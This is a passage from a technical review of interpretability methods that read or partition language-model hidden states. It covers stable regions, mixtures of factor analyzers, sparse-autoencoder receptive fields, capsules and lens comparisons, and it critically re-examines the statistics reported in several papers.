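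A position can also be cut off from its context in more than one way. One could delete the contributions of other positions and either set the position's weight on itself to 1 or leave it unchanged. Suppose a layer has only attention, and its head turns $(2,1)$ into $(0,2)$. With a weight of 1, the new state is $(2,3)$ and the reading is "Paris". With an original weight of 0.1, it is $(2,\,1.2)$ and the reading is "France". Setting $\delta_t$ to zero requires a weight of 1, but the trained weights don't show that this is the right way to isolate a state.

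### A fact about the model or a definition?

Even without these problems, the label would not necessarily be what the state means. The strongest argument for the label is that it depends only on the model, but the same is true of the logit lens, which uses only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. The two methods give different tokens for the state $(2,1)$, and the model's weights determine both exactly, so being uniquely determined is not a reason to prefer either token.

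Ma and Wolfinger reject the logit lens because representations drift between layers, which makes its readings coarse. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on a standard of correctness other than uniqueness. Their experiments also use such a standard, counting a reading as correct if it names the city where a landmark actually stands. This test can support or count against a label only if the label isn't correct by definition.

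The iLens results support the same conclusion. Weakening the late layers moves the reading away from the region's label but makes expected intermediate concepts easier to find. To argue that the researchers expected the wrong concepts, one would need a reason other than the label.

The label is exactly the token the model would output if the position attended only to itself in the remaining layers, which anyone with the model's weights can check. Calling that token the meaning of the state is a stipulation, and whether it is a good one depends on how useful the readings are. Another concern is that the remaining layers may compute something new during the pass, as the MLP does for $(2,1)$.

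### Are there sharp boundaries in practice?

Any method that reports the top token divides the hidden space into regions according to which token ranks first. This alone doesn't show that the model processes states on either side of a boundary differently. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues looked for boundaries where the model's final hidden state itself changes abruptly in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024).

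They took the last position's states $A$ and $B$ from two prompts after the first layer, and moved from one to the other in 50 equal steps. At each step they inserted the mixture into the run on the first prompt and measured how far the final state had moved:

$$d(\alpha)=\big\|F(A)-F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\big\|,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Here $F$ is the rest of the model, with attention to the first prompt still in place. If the model responded evenly, $d(\alpha)$ would rise in a straight line.

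One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet", and the same text with "in" instead of "very", which it continues with "a". In Qwen2-0.5B, the final state hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions. For pairs they considered similar, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curve of this change was nearly straight, which they take to mean that both states lie in the same region.

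The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so the boundaries aren't simply a product of the architecture. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

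It is less clear that the regions correspond to meanings. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with the flattest curves always ended in the same token, even when the passages had nothing else in common, as with one pair that shared only a final "the". Pairs with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. After one layer, the last position's state probably still reflects mainly its own token, so many of these boundaries may separate tokens rather than concepts. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models distinguish even similar prompts more precisely.

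The results are also evidence against treating linear regions (polytopes) as units of meaning. The last layer of Qwen2-0.5B has 4,864 gates, which switch parts of its MLP on and off. Hundreds or thousands of them changed sign between the start and end of a path that usually crossed only one stable-region boundary. This is a low estimate of the number of polytope boundaries crossed, because it covers a single layer and misses gates that switched and then switched back. However, the gates are smooth, so a change of sign only roughly corresponds to a boundary.

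Most of these crossings seem to make little difference. *Flat oceans* (2026) describes how this can happen in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Much of each image is empty background, where the input to a neuron can be close to zero. A small change can then flip the input's sign while barely affecting the neuron's output. Decision regions, which ignore such crossings, are closer in scale to what Janiak and colleagues found.

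One weakness of their method is that mixing two states can also change the length, and the model might respond to the unusual length. Halfway between two perpendicular states of equal length, the mixture is about 29% shorter than either. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by rotating a state towards another direction, which keeps its length constant. By default, it changes the state after layer 2 and measures the effect at the second-to-last layer, because earlier work had found that the flat stretches become more pronounced with more layers in between.

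One possible explanation is that later layers pull disturbed states back. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), researchers moved hidden states to other points along their main directions of variation. When they did this in the lower layers, the states tended to return towards their usual path, which the researchers interpret as possible error correction. The response varied with the layer and with where they placed the state.

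This evidence for regions is strongest for states from early layers. When Janiak and colleagues mixed states after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of after layer 1, the curves still had a clear jump but were smoother. In all their runs, the model could also attend to the rest of the prompt, so the boundaries they found apply to a particular context. A self-only pass removes that context, so its boundaries may be elsewhere.

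## Regions fitted to recorded activations

Token cells and linear regions follow from a model's weights, so they exist even in parts of the space that no prompt reaches. Other methods fit regions to recorded hidden states, which papers on this subject usually call activations. A researcher runs the model on a large body of text, records the states at one layer, and looks for the parts of the space they occupy on that text. What the resulting regions mean has to be worked out separately, because the fit doesn't involve the vocabulary.

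### Which region, and where in it

K-means is the simplest method of this kind. It places a chosen number of centroids among the states and assigns each state to the nearest one, which produces a Voronoi diagram. However, it ignores that states may spread further in some directions than in others. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from 1996 that also learns how each region spreads. A state in region $k$ has the form

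$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid, and the columns of $W_k$ are the directions in which its states mainly vary. The vector $z$ holds a state's coordinates along those directions, and $\epsilon$ is noise with a separate variance for each entry. The diagonal matrix $\Psi$ contains these variances. The states in a region then follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $C_k = W_kW_k^\top + \Psi$.

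The model describes a state in two steps. The probability that the state belongs to region $k$, called the region's responsibility, tells us which region it is in:

$$R_k(h) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(h\mid\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(h\mid\mu_j,C_j)}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the region's overall share of states. The estimated coordinates tell us where in the region it lies:

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}\,W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

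For example, suppose two equally common regions have centroids at $(2,2)$ and $(5,6)$. In both, $W_k$ is the single column $(0,2)$ and the noise variance is 1, so states within each region have a variance of 1 in the first entry and 5 in the second. The state $(2,6)$ is 4 units from the first centroid and 3 from the second, so k-means would assign it to the second. The mixture instead gives the first region a responsibility of 95%, because the state differs from the first centroid only in the high-variance entry and from the second only in the low-variance entry. The state's coordinate in the first region is $\hat z = 8/5 = 1.6$, which places it at $(2,2)+1.6\,(0,2)=(2,\,5.2)$. The model treats the remaining 0.8 as noise.

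When a region has several directions, rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves doesn't change the covariance. The data therefore determine the subspace the columns span but not the individual columns, so a single column need not correspond to any concept.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures for two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region, and was trained on 100 million states recorded on text from the Pile. They ran K-means on 4 million states to get the starting centroids, then used gradient descent on all the parameters to make the recorded states as probable as possible.

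### How the regions get their names

Some regions are narrow. One in Llama covers the token "National" in different contexts, and its main directions separate sports leagues from committees and congresses. Others are broad, such as one for genres of film and fiction. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions.

A concept can also extend over several neighbouring regions, as emotions do. In a sample of 670 regions, a language model judged from examples that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. Comparing these rates with those for randomly chosen regions in place of the neighbours would show how much of this is due to proximity. The number of regions is a setting of the method, so it doesn't show how many concepts the model has.

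To name a region, Shafran and colleagues collect the pieces of text whose states are most probable under it and ask a language model to describe them in one sentence. The name can therefore be a phrase, which most lenses can't produce. But it is another model's description of the region's most typical members, and it may not fit a state near the edge. The researchers also instruct the model to give a description even when the examples are uninformative, so a region without a theme still gets a name.

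Responsibilities always add up to 1, so every state gets a region, even if it resembles nothing in the training text. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the model reconstructs such states poorly, so a large reconstruction error is a reason to distrust the reading.

They also compared the mixtures with published sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a state by adding up many directions instead of one centroid and one offset. For 50 states per method, they measured what share of the parts' total length belonged to parts that made sense in context. This share averaged 96% for the mixtures and 29% for the autoencoders. But the tests differed. Human annotators judged whether a state's offset placed it among similar examples in its region, while a language model checked whether the published description of each autoencoder direction fitted the text. A mixture also has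 only two parts to explain, and a broad theme is easier to match than a specific one.

The paper's table shows that the mixtures reconstructed states more accurately than sparse autoencoders in some settings, although the paper states that the autoencoders were more accurate in all of them. At layer 8 of Llama, the mixtures' mean squared error was 0.004 to 0.005, against 0.023 for the autoencoder. At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture had a slightly lower error than the autoencoder. K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a mixture of the same size, so the local directions capture information that the centroids miss.

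### Can one find and change a variable this way?

Shafran and colleagues used activation patching to test whether their decomposition isolates information that the model uses. They replaced only the part of a hidden state that supposedly holds a variable, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. The variable is a city's continent, country or language in the RAVEL tasks, and the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question in the MCQA task.

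The table gives accuracy in percent. PCA is principal component analysis. DBM and DAS are supervised methods that learn from task examples which entries (DBM) or directions (DAS) of the state to replace.

| Model | Task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
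| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the sparse autoencoders on all eight tasks and DBM on five, but DAS beat MFA on six, by a wide margin on MCQA. MFA did better than the autoencoders partly because it was fitted to the tasks' own training data, whereas the autoencoders were general-purpose. These tests used small mixtures, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, instead of the 12 large ones. MFA also needed labelled examples at the end to learn which regions and coordinates to replace.

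On RAVEL in Gemma, using only the centroids left the scores almost unchanged, and Shafran and colleagues conclude that the RAVEL variables depend mainly on which region a state is in. But a single factor analyzer, which has only one region, also matched the full mixture. Either method seems to be enough there, so the RAVEL scores are not evidence for regions in particular. On MCQA in Gemma, centroids alone scored 39% and a single factor analyzer 35%, compared with 80% for the mixture. This gap is much better evidence that the model stores an answer's position in directions that differ from region to region.

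To steer the model, the researchers moved the last hidden state of the prompt "I think that" part of the way to a centroid:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

They tried 15 values of $\alpha$ and had GPT-4o-mini rate the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched the region's description. In Gemma, with the best setting for each centroid, the median combined score was roughly twice that of sparse-autoencoder directions. In Llama, it was about a third higher, with weaker results at layer 8. Writing the concept into the prompt worked better than either method. An inaccurate description of a region lowers the score even if the intervention has a consistent effect.

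Moving the state towards a centroid worked better than adding the centroid to it, with mean scores of 0.24 and 0.12 in a trial on 100 centroids at layer 18 of Gemma. For sparse autoencoders, adding a direction was slightly better than moving towards it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how reconstructions from a dictionary of directions form a cone that extends to infinity, while those from a dictionary of points stay within a bounded shape with those points as corners. A centroid is a place where states occur, and adding it to a state that is already some distance from the origin can move the state well past that place.

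### Regions implied by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also divide the space into regions, although people usually describe them in terms of directions. Each dictionary entry $i$ computes a score $w_i\cdot h+b_i$, and a nonlinear function determines whether the entry is active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) calls the set of states that activate an entry its receptive field. To respond to one concept and nothing else, an entry needs a receptive field that fits the region where that concept's states lie. The type of autoencoder limits the shapes its receptive fields can take, and therefore which concepts it can isolate.

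In ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, an entry's receptive field is one side of a flat boundary, as for any ReLU neuron. A single entry can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ highest scores, so whether an entry is active also depends on the other entries' scores. Its receptive field is a union of pyramid-shaped pieces, which can fit concepts that differ in angle even if no single flat boundary separates them. But TopK uses the same $k$ for every state, which suits concepts of equal dimension, and models seem to represent some concepts along one direction and others, such as the days of the week, as a circle in a plane.

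Hindupur and colleagues found that autoencoders missed concepts that broke these assumptions, both in artificial data and in real hidden states. Their new autoencoder, SpaDE, allows for both properties and found concepts that the others had missed. Failing to find a concept with one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Several entries together can do more than one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set $C$ of states and write $D$ for all the other states in the data. One ReLU entry can separate $C$ from $D$ exactly when their convex hulls don't meet, including the boundary of the hull of $D$:

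$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing$$

If one requires several entries to be active at once, the condition is weaker:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing$$

Suppose one concept is at the origin of a plane and four examples of another are at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. No straight line separates the origin from all four, so one entry can't isolate it. Four entries that are active together can, because each excludes one of the outer points. No combination of active entries can isolate the four outer points from the origin, because ReLU entries are all active together only on a convex region, and any convex region containing those points also contains the origin. These conditions determine only whether suitable entries could exist, and training may still fail to find them.

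Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between detecting a concept and separating it. A region must include all of a concept's examples to detect it, and must also exclude everything else to separate it. Detection alone is easy, since a region that covers the entire space detects every concept.

### The capsule

The difference between detection and separation is essential for interpreting Capsule Lens. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, start from labelled examples of a concept and describe the region that their states occupy with a fixed shape. A capsule is the part of a cone that lies between two distances from the origin:

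$$\mathcal C = \left\{h:\; 1-\frac{h\cdot a}{\|h\|}\le s,\;\; n_{\text{low}}\le\|h\|\le n_{\text{high}}\right\}$$

The unit vector $a$ is the axis of the cone, the span $s$ sets the cone's width, and the two norms are the shortest and longest lengths allowed.

The fit needs no training. The axis is the average of the examples' states after each is scaled to length 1, with the average itself then scaled to length 1. The span is the largest cosine distance between an example and the axis, and the norm limits are the smallest and largest lengths among the examples. For the states $(3,4)$ and $(8,6)$, the axis is the upward diagonal. Both states are about 8 degrees from it and their lengths are 5 and 10, so the capsule contains every vector within that angle of the diagonal whose length is between 5 and 10.

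Tang and colleagues fitted each capsule to 50 examples and used two measures to check it on new ones. Coverage, $\rho^+$, is the share of new examples of the concept that fall inside the capsule. If $\rho^-$ is the share of non-examples that fall inside, the disentanglement score is

$$\mathrm{Dis} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^++\rho^-}$$

A capsule's score is the chance that a state inside it belongs to the concept, assuming examples and non-examples are equally common. A capsule that contains the same fraction of each scores 0.5.

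Mean coverage was 0.943 across about 260,000 capsules, but the disentanglement scores were much weaker. Rearranging the disentanglement formula gives $\rho^-=\rho^+(1-\mathrm{Dis})/\mathrm{Dis}$, so the reported averages give a rough estimate of how many non-examples each kind of capsule contained.

| Model | Concepts | Coverage | Disentanglement | Implied share of non-examples inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
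| Qwen2-VL-2B, image encoder | Objects in photos | 0.946 | 0.504 | 93% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Objects in photos | 0.941 | 0.551 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Labelled word meanings | 0.937 | 0.566 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Terms in maths problems | 0.932 | 0.607 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Groups of tokens (lexical) | 0.950 | 0.786 | 26% |

In Qwen2-VL's image encoder, a capsule for an object contains about 95% of new photos with that object and 93% of photos without it. Because the capsule contains almost all photos, it can have high coverage and still have a separation score near 0.5.

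The high coverage follows largely from the way the capsule is fitted. If a new example comes from the same distribution as the 50 old ones, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 51. The chance that it exceeds the previous maximum is therefore 1/51. A capsule has three limits of this kind, one for the span and two for length, so one expects coverage of about

$$1-\frac{3}{51}=0.941$$

This reasoning applies to any collection of states, including a random one. It also predicts coverage of 0.885 for capsules fitted to 25 examples, where Tang and colleagues measured 0.878, and 0.970 for capsules fitted to 100, where they measured 0.971. For a shape with only the two length limits, it predicts 0.961, and they measured 0.962. Coverage near 0.94 is therefore no evidence that a concept's states form a compact region, which has to be shown by disentanglement.

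The lexical score of 0.79 shows real separation, but token identity may be the main cause, because these concepts are groups of tokens and a hidden state usually retains much information about its own token. The score fell towards the later layers, which is consistent with this explanation. Using equal numbers of examples and non-examples also makes the score higher than it would be in ordinary text. If one token in a hundred belonged to the concept, only about 4% of the states inside an average lexical capsule would be examples of it.

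When Tang and colleagues tightened the boundaries by replacing the extremes with limits based on the central 80% of examples, disentanglement rose by 0.06 for visual concepts and 0.14 for lexical ones, but coverage fell by about a third. They kept the wider boundaries. They say they chose the capsule for its simplicity and do not claim that concepts have this shape.

A capsule's simplicity makes it easier to follow a concept through training, because the capsule's axis, span and norms can be compared between checkpoints. During the pretraining of a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, the average span of 1,000 concepts in the last block fell by more than half, from about 0.61 to 0.28. In a smaller study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning on maths problems left most of 18 concepts unchanged, but the span for "minute" in layer 27 fell from 0.711 to 0.594. That result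 is less secure, because the span depends on the single most distant of 50 examples. In a separate test, using the 95th percentile instead of the maximum shortened spans by 17% to 29%, about as much as the 16% fall for "minute", so movement of two or three states could account for that fall.

### A region of directions

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fit a region to probe directions instead of hidden states, because a probe's direction changes with the examples used to train it. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", GPT-4o wrote 5,000 texts about the concept and 5,000 others. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a linear probe on the states of the texts' last tokens, and repeated this 1,000 times. They described the resulting 1,000 directions with a Gaussian distribution, using their mean and a separate variance for each entry. They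 call this a Gaussian concept subspace, though it is a distribution over directions and not a linear subspace.

Directions drawn from near the middle of the cloud classified texts about as well as the original probes, and sometimes better. Related concepts, such as different sports events, also had similar directions. But the width of the cloud mostly reflects how much a probe varies between samples of 2,000 texts. With larger samples, the probes would agree more closely and the cloud would shrink, even though the concept would be the same. The width is therefore a useful measure of uncertainty about the direction, but not of how many kinds of bird the model distinguishes.

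Zhao and colleagues used the directions to make Llama-2-7B write joyful film reviews when asked for angry ones. The average of directions drawn within one standard deviation of the mean reached a joyfulness score of 2.98 at its best strength, against 3.02 for a single probe trained on all the data. The joyful reviews were somewhat more fluent with the average than with the probe. Averages over wider ranges, up to five standard deviations, peaked between 2.46 and 2.72. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that directions near the centre represent the concept better. However, the average of many draws from a symmetric cloud should be close to its centre whatever the range, so all five averages were probably almost the same vector. If so, the differences between their scores reflect noise, which is larger than the 0.04 gap between the best average and the single probe.

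### Are concept regions convex?

Gärdenfors's theory predicts that natural concepts occupy convex regions. *Spaces in the Brain* connects this to the psychology of prototypes, since positions in a convex region can be more or less central, just as a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Convexity isn't guaranteed before the output layer, but one can measure it there.

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* measures the convexity of class regions in two ways, using networks that classify images, sounds, body movements, blood cells and text. The first measure places ten equally spaced points on the straight line between the hidden states of two inputs that the network puts in the same class. The remaining layers then process each point, and the score is the share of points that end up in that class. The second measure allows for curved regions. It links each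 recorded state to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path along these links between two states of the same class, and calculates the share of states on the path that belong to that class.

Both scores were well above chance in every domain, and training a network on the class labels generally raised them. For the path measure, chance is about one divided by the number of classes, or 5% for the text network, which sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. States of the same class tend to be neighbours anyway, so this baseline is easy to beat. The straight-line measure has a similar weakness, because points near either end usually keep their class even if the region has a gap in the middle.

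The researchers also tested Gärdenfors's suggestion that convexity helps learning. Classes whose regions were more convex before training on the labels tended to be easier to recognise afterwards, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the variation between classes. The results suggest that approximate convexity is common in trained networks but doesn't strongly predict how well a network learns a concept.

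K-means produces convex regions, but some other methods in this section don't. In a mixture of factor analyzers, the boundaries curve where neighbouring regions have different covariances, and a broad region can surround a narrow one. A capsule usually isn't convex because it excludes vectors below a minimum length. In the earlier example, $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ both have length 5 and lie inside, but their midpoint, $(3.5,\,3.5)$, has length 4.95 and lies outside.

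### What each method requires

The main practical difference is whether the researcher has to name the concepts before or after the fit.

| Method | Labels | Choices before the fit | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analyzers | None | Number of regions and of directions in each | 100 million states per mixture | K-means, then gradient descent |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | Type, dictionary size and sparsity | A large body of text | Gradient descent |
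| Capsule | Examples of each concept | Boundary rule | 50 states per concept | One average and three extremes |
| Gaussian concept subspace | Examples and non-examples | Number of probes and size of each sample | 10,000 texts per concept | 1,000 probes per concept and layer |

Methods without labels can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, but someone then has to name thousands of regions or directions. These methods also need a new fit for each layer or model, and the largest mixture for Llama stores about 1.4 billion numbers for a single layer. A capsule takes seconds to fit once the states are available, so it suits comparisons across many layers and checkpoints, but it can only describe concepts that someone has already collected examples of. Gaussian concept subspaces also need labels, and they take a lot of data and computation to fit, with 160,000 generated texts and 16,000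 probes per layer for 16 concepts.

The compute a mixture needs depends on how much of the space it has to cover. For the RAVEL tasks, Shafran and colleagues needed no more than 50 regions per layer, because the states all came from prompts of a few known kinds. A mixture this small takes little compute, but it doesn't describe states from other kinds of text.

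## When different methods read the same hidden state differently

Ma and Wolfinger used three methods that need no training to read Phi-2's hidden state at "is" in the prompt "The capital of France is", at each of the model's 32 layers. Patchscopes gives "Paris" from about layer 6 onward, while the logit lens and the Geometric Lens give the model's final answer only from around layer 24 or 25. Somewhere between layers 20 and 25, the Geometric Lens, unlike the other two, has "Paris" without a leading space as its top token, which is a different token from the one the model finally outputs.

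Ma and Wolfinger conclude that the model first retrieves the right fact and then fits it to the grammar of the sentence. They may be right, but the phase could also be a side effect of the self-only pass. The difference is slight for someone interested in the concept. Banayeeanzade and colleagues count up to six forms of a target word (lower case, title case and capitals, each with and without a leading space) as one concept in their iLens experiments. By that rule, the Geometric Lens simply finds Paris a few layers earlier.

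The gap between layer 6 and layer 24 matters more. Patchscopes and the Geometric Lens both run the state through the model's own layers, but in Patchscopes the position can also attend to the inspection prompt, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". That prompt doesn't mention France, so the state at layer 6 seems to carry information that helps produce "Paris", even though the Geometric Lens can't get the answer from it. The layers after the patch can still compute the capital, so the model need not have computed it by layer 6.

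One famous capital is weak evidence about when readings settle in general. When Ma and Wolfinger averaged the readings over prompts about 249 countries, Patchscopes settled around layer 18 instead of layer 6. They plotted each token by its position along the first principal component of the embedding matrix, where London, Paris, Beijing and Vienna lie close together. The plot can therefore show when a lens begins to give city names, but not whether it gives the right city.

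Ma and Wolfinger also trained an autoencoder that compresses each final state to two numbers and rebuilds the state from them, with a penalty if the rebuilt state lands in another token's cell. On the resulting map, Patchscopes has the shortest path to "Paris", and the Geometric Lens has the path that crosses the most cells. They interpret these many crossings as the model gradually refining its answer. A noisy lens would also produce a path that crosses many cells, so the map can't be used to tell which path is right.

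### A test with misleading cities

Ma and Wolfinger compared the lenses on prompts that have a known answer but that the model usually gets wrong. One prompt describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then continues "The Louvre Museum is located in the city of". The swap doesn't affect the Louvre, so the right answer is still Paris, but Phi-2 answers "Lyon". GPT-5.5 wrote 100 facts like the one about the Louvre for each of Paris, London and Berlin, and the researchers put a swap of two other cities before each fact.

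They then took each lens's top token at layer 20 as the answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts where that token was the right city. The first row is the model's ordinary output.

| Method | Phi-2: Paris / London / Berlin | Gemma-2-2B: Paris / London / Berlin | Gemma-2-9B: Paris / London / Berlin | Llama-3.1-8B: Paris / London / Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 15 / 19 | 0 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 0 |
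| Logit lens | 5 / 15 / 0 | 7 / 52 / 16 | 32 / 1 / 24 | 7 / 19 / 1 |
| Patchscopes | 55 / 25 / 13 | 9 / 39 / 27 | 41 / 3 / 29 | 2 / 3 / 2 |
| Geometric Lens | 56 / 31 / 49 | 25 / 61 / 59 | 41 / 6 / 50 | 13 / 28 / 36 |

Averaged over the 12 combinations, the Geometric Lens is right 38% of the time, Patchscopes 21% and the logit lens 15%, compared with 4% for the models' outputs. The Geometric Lens's lead is clearest on Berlin, where it is at least 21 percentage points ahead of the next lens in every model. On Paris, it ties with Patchscopes in Gemma-2-9B and leads by one prompt in 100 in Phi-2, although the paper's text describes both as wins. The logit lens does no better than the models' outputs in three of the 12 combinations, although the text describes large improvements for all three lenses.

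The choice of layer 20 favours the Geometric Lens. Ma and Wolfinger chose it because that lens had given factually correct tokens at layers 20 to 25 of Phi-2. On the France prompt, the logit lens did not give the answer until around layer 24, so layer 20 may be too early to test it. Layer 20 is also at a different relative depth in different models, 63% of the way through Phi-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, 77% through Gemma-2-2B and 48% through Gemma-2-9B. A fairer test would choose the best layer for each lens and model on a separate set of prompts, or report every layer.

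Ma and Wolfinger leave the tuned lens out of the comparison because it needs training, and the Jacobian lens because it depends on a sparsity level and its decomposition isn't unique. The objections to the Jacobian lens apply to splitting a state into J-lens vectors, but the lens's ordinary ranking of tokens involves no sparsity level and is unique once the matrix is fixed. They could have included that ranking in this test without any changes.

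A correct answer is also hard to interpret here. After layer 20, the state can't attend to "Marseille" and "Lyon" again in any of the three lenses, so the misleading words have no further influence. But in the Geometric Lens and Patchscopes, the remaining MLPs may compute "Paris" from information about the Louvre, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had identified the city by layer 20. The scoring also gives a lens no credit for correctly reporting Lyon if the state at layer 20 does represent Lyon.

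### Comparisons on many models

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared lenses on a much larger scale, with 18 language models and 14 models that process images. The text tasks, which they took from Anthropic's research, look for five kinds of concept:

- the intended word behind a misspelling
- the English equivalent of foreign words, and related concepts
- the unstated middle step of a two-step question
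- an intermediate result or pending operation in arithmetic
- a calculation the model was told to do in its head while writing an unrelated sentence.

The image tasks involve finding shapes, colours, objects, attributes and actions in the hidden states for the relevant part of a picture. Each task has 50 samples.

The paper's main measure is Pass@10, the share of cases in which the expected concept is among the ten highest-ranked tokens, averaged over layers. The table gives the average over five tasks for the models the paper reports in most detail. It includes the embedding lens, which ranks tokens by cosine similarity between their input embeddings and the hidden state.

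| Tasks | Model | Logit lens | Embedding lens | Jacobian lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Qwen3.5-9B | 16.2% | 19.0% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Text | Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6% | 14.2% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 29.4% |
| Text | Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Text | Gemma3-12B | 23.0% | 0.3% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 27.9% |
| Text | OLMo3-7B | 16.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 28.2% |
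| Images | Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.1% | 4.1% | 13.3% | 25.1% | 54.7% |
| Images | Qwen3.5-9B | 23.5% | 23.5% | 38.8% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Images | Qwen3.5-27B | 22.9% | 3.1% | 38.5% | 31.6% | 56.7% |
| Images | InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 10.3% | 38.7% | 43.5% | 63.3% |
| Images | Show-o2-7B | 15.7% | 26.5% | 47.6% | 54.4% | 79.0% |

On images, iLens had the highest Pass@10 on every task in all five models, but the size of its lead varied a lot. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the example the paper highlights, it scored 54.66% against 25.12% for Patchscopes, while in Qwen3.5-9B it led by only about three points. Across all 14 models, iLens averaged 56.6% and the Jacobian lens 31.2%.

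Some of the image scores may reflect knowledge of the category, such as colour, rather than the particular concept, such as red. The colour task uses computer-generated scenes whose objects come in eight colours, and the instruction before the image asks the model to describe shapes and colours. A lens that put all eight colours in its top ten at every object would always pass. Checking how often the top ten also contain colours the object doesn't have would show whether this is happening. This explanation is less plausible for everyday objects, where there are many more possible answers and iLens still scored highest.

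The Jacobian lens may also have scored low on images because it was fitted only to text. This would be true if Banayeeanzade and colleagues used Jacobians averaged over ordinary text, as in the original method.

The results on text are closer. Across all 18 language models, iLens averaged 24.5% and the Jacobian lens 16.8%. An ablation with the default settings gave iLens 22.5% on 18 language models, so a gap of about two points is weak evidence of a real difference. iLens had the best average in four of the five models in the table but was best in only nine of the 25 combinations of model and task. It does well on average partly because it rarely fails completely, while the other methods score very high on some tasks and very low on others.

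The embedding lens found the intended word behind a misspelling in 82.1% of cases in Qwen3.5-9B and 89.2% in OLMo3-7B, compared with 15.6% and 34.9% for iLens. In Gemma3-12B, the embedding lens scored only 0.1% on the same task. The model recovers the intended word from its input, so comparing the hidden state with input embeddings is a natural way to find it, but this evidently doesn't work in every model.

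Patchscopes beat iLens on arithmetic in four of the five models, with 62.0% against 32.3% in Qwen3.5-9B and 61.9% against 14.2% in Qwen3-4B. This result looks suspicious because the default inspection prompt contains the example "135->135", which may lead the model to predict a number whatever state it receives. There are only ten digits, so a top ten made up of digits contains every single-digit result. Patchscopes also scored almost the same in the three Qwen models (62.0%, 62.0% and 61.9%), as one might expect if its scores depended mainly on the prompt. Running the same inspection prompt with unrelated states would show how much of the score comes from the prompt.

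This affects Qwen3-4B, the only model in the table for which iLens doesn't have the best average. Patchscopes leads 22.9% to 19.7%, but without the arithmetic task, iLens would lead 21.1% to 13.1%.

### How much does the Jacobian lens add to the logit lens?

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the two lenses agree closely in Claude's last several layers, and that the logit lens captures much of the same structure overall, though somewhat less reliably.

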